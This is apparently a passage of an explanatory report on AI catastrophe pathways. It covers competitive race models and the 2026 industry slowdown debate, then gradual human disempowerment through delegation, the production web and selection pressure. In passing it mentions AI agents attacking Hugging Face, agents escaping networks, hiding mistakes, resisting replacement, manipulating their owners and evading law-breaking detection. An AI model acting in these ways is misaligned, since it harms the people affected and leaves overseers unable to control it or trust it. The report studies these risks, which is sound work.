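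*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a terrible disaster may not make competitors careful, because winners and losers would suffer it alike. Suppose each developer in the example also loses 1,000 if the disaster happens. A developer whose rival is rushing faces the same 30% risk whether or not it rushes too, so the extra loss gives it a reason to hold back only while both are still careful.

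*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma between states and rejects it. It argues that winning may bring smaller gains than people think, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The table omits this effect on opponents because it treats the rival's choice as fixed.

### How a close race lowers safety

Developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

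A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by setting its own safety below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays if

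$$s-D > s(1-e), \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader stays ahead only if its safety level is at most *D*/*e*. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader picks the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*, the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, there is no risk.

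Even teams that care about avoiding disaster could reach the dangerous outcome in many small steps. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader might begin at full safety. The trailing team cuts its own safety to just below 0.9 and moves ahead, the leader cuts slightly to get back in front, and the cuts continue until the leader is at 0.2 and the trailing team at 0.1. At that point, another cut would no longer make the trailing team better off. The leader can then expect a payoff of 0.2 and the other team 0.1. If both had stayed at full safety, the same team would have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5.

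The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but more dangerous outcomes can also be stable. If the trailing team has set its safety even lower, the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team that abandons every precaution gains only one point. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

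| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. This does not hold when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

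Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other. A team that knows nothing about the field must choose one level of safety for every possible race, including those it would win easily, whereas teams that know each other's capabilities cut safety whenever the race is close. They therefore think secrecy could sometimes help, although they add that it could also make trust harder to build. They have more confidence in merging teams and reducing enmity.

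### Races that last longer than one move

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold each other back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, but racing is not. A firm can pause today and resume tomorrow, so it does not lose everything by waiting.

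Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint in this game is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that a rival is close gives teams a reason to cut safety when they have only one choice to make, but if they can respond to each other for years, information about the rival also lets them check that it has not broken a truce. AI companies release new models every few months, so the repeated game seems the better guide, at least until one of them is close to a decisive advantage.

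Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of competing firms affects the balance between speed and safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows it down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that staying out of the race would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it has little to lose by joining and trying to win.

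In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' analysis, competition does not always reduce safety. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can improve safety, because they can invest more in both safety and speed. A firm that credibly commits to a slower pace can also lead its competitors to slow down. The researchers see some merit in a cautious public project for a similar reason.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare racing with a common rule. In its example, three developers are moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule makes them all put the same smaller share of their computing into capability research, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The extra time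 lowers the risk because safety research continues while capabilities advance more slowly.

Each developer in Gan's model goes too fast because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. But Gan adjusted the strength of the prize motive until it produced the assumed racing speed, and took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calculation therefore estimates how strong the motive would have to be if developers raced at that speed, but it cannot show that they do.

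Gan also finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace because nobody could get ahead. This conflicts with the concern about access in the single-actor route, since publishing everything might slow the race between companies while giving dangerous instructions to everyone else. Gan accepts that real releases differ from this ideal because they arrive late, leave out private work and reach foreign rivals.

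People in a laboratory race also respond strongly to their position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and varied the maximum risk across three groups. Their choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, however, whereas a developer in the race models endangers everyone. Unlike the participants, a company's board also has lawyers, investors and more time to think.

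### Three assumptions behind the race models

Many of these models give a large prize to whoever finishes first. The AI industry is not much like that at present. Several companies sell similar products, a company a month behind the leader still has customers, and even open-weight AI models are only months behind the best closed ones. However, races can happen without a single prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout and still race when the danger is low, because each gains from being more capable than the other. A short lead could also matter much more once AI systems do most AI research, since the leader might use its better system to extend the lead. Developers may also race because they believe the winner will take everything, even if they are wrong.

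The assumption that safety slows developers down is partly true by definition, because Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability. But some safety work improves the product. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their files, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that users would also have disliked. Carelessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI had to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result.

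Customers are less likely to pay for protection against a rare disaster that mostly harms other people. A nine-day test of whether an agent hides its mistakes may find a problem that customers would have noticed anyway. A month spent checking whether a model would resist replacement in an unusual situation probably won't improve sales, and it uses computers and researchers that could have worked on the next model. The race models fit this second kind of testing much better than they fit ordinary quality control.

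They also assume that a disaster harms everyone. That seems right for a permanent loss of control, but after a smaller accident the responsible company may face lawsuits, lose customers and have to stop work, which gives it its own reasons to prevent one. A company could learn to avoid such accidents and still invest too little in preventing a catastrophe. Developers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. One that thinks the danger is negligible will race even where Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case would call for restraint, and the others have to respond to its behaviour rather than to the true risk.

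### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have made their safety requirements depend partly on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Similarly, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would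 do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The argument that one more developer adds little risk is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already use one company's model to plan an attack, a second company prevents little by refusing to help them. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system might escape separately. If two developers each run an independent 5% risk of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is 9.75%, almost double the risk from one developer.

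A promise to be careful as long as others are could still support cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. But each firm must be able to see what the others are doing, and these two provisions describe only when a company may lower its standards. If all developers adopted them, carelessness at one company might permit all the others to lower their standards too.

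### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The situation they described is close to a prisoner's dilemma.

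Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about the speed of development. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

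In an essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, the essay came days after a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". President Trump said "very negative forces" were to blame for exaggerated concerns.

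Antitrust law makes it difficult for rival companies to agree to slow down, even if their leaders want to, because competitors who jointly restrict what they produce can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce published answers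 from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit may well fail, because publicly supporting a policy is very different from making a secret deal, but it could still discourage companies from discussing a slowdown in detail. A law that limited every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

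On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan reports that the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would therefore not slow the race, although the audits could reduce risk in other ways. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities undermine restraint, so audits that revealed what companies were building internally might make a later agreement easier to keep.

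### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company had gone public 11 days earlier after raising $81 billion, so it had new shareholders who might object to a delay.

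This is good evidence that competition does not completely prevent a company from slowing down. It is weaker evidence against the race models, because in *Racing to the Precipice* a team with a comfortable lead can take more safety precautions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had described Anthropic in September as the company that was winning.

The delay is also small. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and its competitors do not have to wait. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress and could be wrong by a large factor, but even a postponement ten times as long would be only about a month.

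Anthropic made a second promise that may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that includes speed limits of this general kind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the additional year or two that Amodei hoped for in his first essay.

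Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the new promises amount to slowing down to 85. That fairly describes how much time the promises would gain directly. But a first step might also be worth taking for its effect on others, and race models differ on how large that effect would be. University of Chicago researchers expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's calculations, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everybody. A voluntary promise that Anthropic describes as an experiment is probably not the credible commitment the Chicago researchers have in mind.

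Amodei has long argued that good conduct can spread through competition. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", researchers choose the more responsible employer, and rivals notice and adopt the same practices. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far those practices reduce the risk, and Mowshowitz thinks that even the best of them are badly inadequate.

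### The United States and China

A government could require all its own companies to slow down, but not those of another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would leave less time to solve alignment, take resources away from safety research and make it harder to cooperate on that research. Officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

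Enmity helps describe the difference between companies and states. An American company might dislike losing to another but still expect to live comfortably afterwards. But Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he opposes stopping development partly for this reason. Some officials might even think a rival state's success would be worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out, but their derivation suggests such enmity would lower the leader's safety still further.

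How much the United States can slow AI development depends on its lead over China, which is large in computing power but only about three months in publicly available models. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

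The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

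An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI agent escaped into Chinese networks and looked like a deliberate attack. But neither government would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI. For restraint to last, each side would need a way to detect a secret project early enough to respond. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could nevertheless lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is more plausible if they are in something like the assurance game, where the danger is high and each side mainly fears that the other will go ahead. Two governments that disagree about the danger could also disagree about which game they are in.

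### Is the race real, or an excuse?

A developer can justify what it already wanted to do by saying it has to race because others are racing, and governments can use the same argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common explanation for why anyone is still building superintelligence, which is that someone else would build it otherwise.

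Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that Amodei is the right person to fix it, since his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can meet demanding requirements more easily than a new competitor. A company's warnings about catastrophe also suggest that its products are extraordinarily powerful, which can help it attract investors.

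The race models do not show whether a call for regulation is sincere. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a company can keep racing and ask for regulation without hypocrisy. But a company that wanted to keep out newcomers might ask for the same rules. Several papers on these models even recommend fewer competitors, which would suit established companies.

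The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of its supporters' motives than the warnings that accompany it. A limit on how quickly the most capable models can advance mostly restricts the leading developers, whereas an expensive licence for every developer mostly restricts newcomers. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety improves, which would restrict Anthropic. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments for commercial models. Their effect on small companies would depend on where lawmakers set the threshold for requiring them.

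Even if competition causes risk, removing it would not make developers as careful as the public might want. Gan's common rule maximises what the developers expect to gain and leaves out losses to people with no stake in those developers. A single company with no rivals would have more time for safety, but it could still hurry if its managers wanted profits sooner or thought the danger was small.

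## Gradual handover of decisions that nobody chose as a whole

Humans could also lose control through millions of small decisions to let an AI system do a job. Each decision is sensible for the person who makes it, and unlike rival developers, that person may not realise they are taking a risk. This gradual handover usually ends in passive loss of control and does not require the AI systems to resist anyone.

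### How delegation becomes hard to undo

Suppose two insurance companies each pay $30 for an employee to settle a storm damage claim. An AI system can do it for $3, or for $13 if an employee checks the result. Both companies adopt the system and check every result. After a year in which the checkers change very few decisions, one company stops checking. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects companies to remove oversight in this way to save money, once months or years have passed without any need for corrections, and then to give the AI vaguer tasks and more powers.

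The insurer that stopped checking can now charge less, so customers move to it, and the careful insurer has to copy it or shrink. This can happen without anyone wanting less human control, because the customers only want cheaper insurance.

Meanwhile, experienced employees retire and the companies do not replace them. This loss of skill can begin before an AI system is able to do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to settle claims in five years has little reason to learn how, and companies have little reason to teach her. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a sudden failure of accountability, in which reviewers cannot keep up with a system's decisions as it makes them, from a slow one, in which accountability weakens over years.

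Suppose a regulator then discovers that the AI system has been rejecting valid claims from one region for years. Both companies can still switch it off, but they would have to recruit and train thousands of people while families waited months for money to repair their roofs. The regulator therefore settles for a promise to improve the system.

None of these steps is inevitable. A law that made every insurer check its AI's decisions would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Companies can also keep some staff in practice, as airlines do when they have pilots fly by hand. The $10 check might pay for itself if wrong decisions led to lawsuits.

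### The flash crash and the production web

Automated systems have already interacted in ways that none of their owners wanted. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff at two US regulators, traces this flash crash partly to a large investor's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume of trading and made the investor's program sell even faster. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades that had gone through at unrealistic prices.

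The crash is Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffuse responsibility. People could reverse it because a short pause in trading cost almost nothing and the exchanges had records of every trade. The crash ended too quickly for anyone to lose skills or come to depend on the programs, so it is a precedent for only part of the gradual handover route.

The "production web" is their fictional example of a similar problem on a much larger scale. Software companies sell an assistant that studies a firm's finances and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. One company adds a version that can do engineering, including upgrading the assistant itself. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs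 receive generous severance pay.

The assistants learned their goals by imitating business leaders, so the automated companies pursue some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. They prefer to deal with each other because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. The story can be divided into five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it would take to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | Managers let the software run their staff | A company gives up some profit |
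| 2. Competition | Companies that keep human workers fall behind and close | Every company has to stop together, because one that stops alone will fail |
| 3. Closed loop | Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply each other without outside help, and auditors cannot follow what they do | Governments have to agree to act while products are cheap and most people are better off |
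| **4. Reversal fails** | People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but they now depend on the companies for basic needs | At best, decades of hardship and possibly famine; at worst, war with the companies |
| 5. Harm | The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | Humanity may die out before it can organise a defence |

Critch and Russell describe an "inflection point" that people in the story find hard to notice, followed by a slow change that eventually becomes irreversible, though they do not say exactly when. They compare people's dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

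But governments in the story already fail in the third stage, when they could still stop the companies and bear the consequences. They cannot agree on when to do it or how far to go, and they see little harm that would persuade them. Critch (2021) tells an earlier version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where the companies would also be hard to take to court because competition policy judges them by their effect on consumers, who are getting an abundance of cheap goods.

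It is less clear whether the production web could arise without misaligned AI systems. Critch and Russell blame the interaction of many companies, not one misaligned system. But the board members in the story are worried and overwhelmed, and the companies they supposedly run end up destroying what their shareholders need to live. Uuk and colleagues would not call an automated manager aligned if it satisfied its board each quarter while moving steadily away from what the board wants, because it would not be robustly pursuing the objectives people intended. The story seems to depend on many slightly misaligned systems, and competition explains why their owners tolerate them.

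### Competition, measurement and selection

Critch's post gives several versions of the production web story, changing who does what. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whichever people or systems carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead along the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

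If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one AI company would achieve little, because another would take its place. He recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual systems care about human survival. The process does not require misaligned AI systems, since competition could push people out of decisions even if every system did what its owner asked. Critch also thinks some processes of this kind are good, such as competition between organisations to design better safety rules.

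One reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient choice. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may rebel. How much this matters depends on what it costs to look after people. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owners reinvest. Most owners reinvest 99%, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. By the time the others are 10,000 times richer than they started, that group is about 6,900 times richer, so its wealth relative to theirs has fallen by less than a third. If it reinvested half of its income, it would be about 105 times richer, and its relative wealth would have fallen by 99%.

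Feeding and housing people might cost a very rich economy only a few per cent of its income. Keeping people involved in every decision could cost far more, as with the insurer whose human checks raised the cost of processing a claim from $3 to $13. Competition therefore seems more likely to deprive people of influence than of food and housing, at least for a long time.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) emphasises measurement more than competition. In its first part, AI systems trained by trial and error become very good at pursuing goals whose results people can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes much more easily than the crimes it prevents. If it rewards an AI system for reducing reports, the system might deter burglars, but it might also make crimes harder to report or hide evidence of police failures. Similarly, investors might own shares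 in ever more profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they are using the money to change the world.

At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to help them do this, and they train that AI on something measurable too. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society goes. Christiano's version does need misaligned AI systems. He presents these problems as the ones that matter most "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. The second part of his essay is about systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to active loss of control.

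Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three, because companies adapt them for different uses, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works best. Hendrycks compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and rivals will copy it.

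Even a small advantage could add up quickly. Suppose 1% of agents have the weaker rule, and companies copy those agents 5% more often each time they replace their systems. They would become the majority after 95 rounds, which is less than two years if companies replace their agents every week. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish" to describe their effects, not their intentions, just as a lion that kills a rival's cubs does not need to know that this helps its genes to spread.

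But selection can also favour good behaviour, as when farmers bred many animals to be tamer than their wild ancestors. If fines and lost customers led companies to copy agents with weaker rules 5% less often, those agents would almost disappear over the same period. Hendrycks notes that an agent can also spread by only appearing useful, so the outcome depends partly on how well buyers can tell the difference. Bengio, who also expects competition to favour more autonomous AI, adds that companies lobby for laws that let them profit more without doing anything more for society. AI systems that ran companies could try to change the rules they are selected under in the same way. Neither argument has to assume that AI systems are misaligned at the start, because selection can produce misaligned ones.

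### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so companies have to produce things that people want. People can afford those things because companies need workers, whose pay has made up around 60% of the economy for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most of the income would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed it.

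States also depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers or police officers can refuse an order to attack a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or other natural resources. The governments of such states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

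The third example is culture. Harmful beliefs have always spread, but a belief that destroyed every community holding it would usually disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can create and pass on ideas without people. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data for later models, and people found that other companies' models could easily adopt the same character. Sydney did little damage, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

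Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to keep another in check would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for money just as it stopped relying on them for revenue. The companies would also have the money and the motive to influence the state.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have a shrinking say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is much easier to imagine. A government could spend a tiny part of a huge economy on keeping its people comfortable while ignoring their views on everything else.

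In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In one feedback loop she describes, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. Her main scenario, set in 2040, combines such surveillance with manipulation, security threats, economic disruption and violations of rights.

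Accumulative risk does not need misaligned AI systems either, because human misuse and ordinary software faults can do much of the damage. It overlaps only partly with gradual handover, since propaganda, cyberattacks and mass unemployment could bring down a society in which people still made all the important decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the two together as a risk that no single AI system causes. On this view, much of the work of managing the risk would happen after AI systems are in use, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

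### Evidence about delegation

There is good evidence that people accept some of an AI system's mistakes even when their job is to catch them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. The researchers varied how good the first three suggestions were, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accurate work earned extra money. Participants who had to make these corrections were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

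This suggests that a company can weaken human oversight just by making disagreement with the AI more work. But the experiment used a short, low-stakes task and did not follow participants long enough to show whether their skills declined. The researchers could not randomly assign people's attitudes to AI, so sceptics may have done better for other reasons, such as being more careful in general.

A study of doctors in Poland comes closer to measuring a loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, benign tumours that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

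The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But this was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because doctors may find more tumours with the AI than they ever did without it. If the decline is real, though, switching off the AI would leave patients with worse care than they had before doctors started using it. The regulator faced a larger version of this problem with the insurance companies.

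Checking becomes harder still when an AI system produces more than people can read. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to read the code that a colleague writes in a day, and AI agents then produce 20 times as much. Reading all of it would take 20 hours a day.

The engineer would have to skip most of the code, read it much faster or leave much of the checking to AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did with the agents' transcripts. Each of these makes it harder for people to know what their systems contain, though none is necessarily dangerous.

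### Would people notice and stop it?

AI systems that really served their owners would presumably warn them before they lost control. Well-aligned advisers could tell every government how the production web would end and help governments negotiate a way out. Only a few governments would have to agree at first, because a few countries have most of the leading AI companies and computing power. Leaders who expected to die along with everyone else would also have a much stronger motive to cooperate than they do on a problem like climate change. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their own proposals include AI delegates to represent people's interests and better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

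But a warning does not by itself produce an agreement. The people in the production web eventually understand the danger and still cannot coordinate. Rival governments would each need to know that the others were keeping their promises, which is difficult even with good advice. Advisers might also be less reliable than the objection assumes, although this reply works only if they are misaligned. In Christiano's version, people judge their advisers by how satisfied they feel, so they may keep the ones that reassure them.

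The objection is much stronger against extinction in the production web scenario than against relative disempowerment. Almost any government would act on a reliable warning that its whole population was going to die. It might not act on a warning that its citizens would be three times richer in 20 years but have less say in how the country was run, and many of those citizens might accept that trade.

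People may also resist without any advice from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He says they show society sliding towards catastrophe with no real opposition, whereas people have often organised against new technologies or changed how others used them. This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios unfold, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and explain why they might backfire. Christiano also expects some countries to "put on the brakes", but thinks they would quickly fall behind. Jedlička himself is not entirely reassured by opposition, and warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict before such AI arrives.

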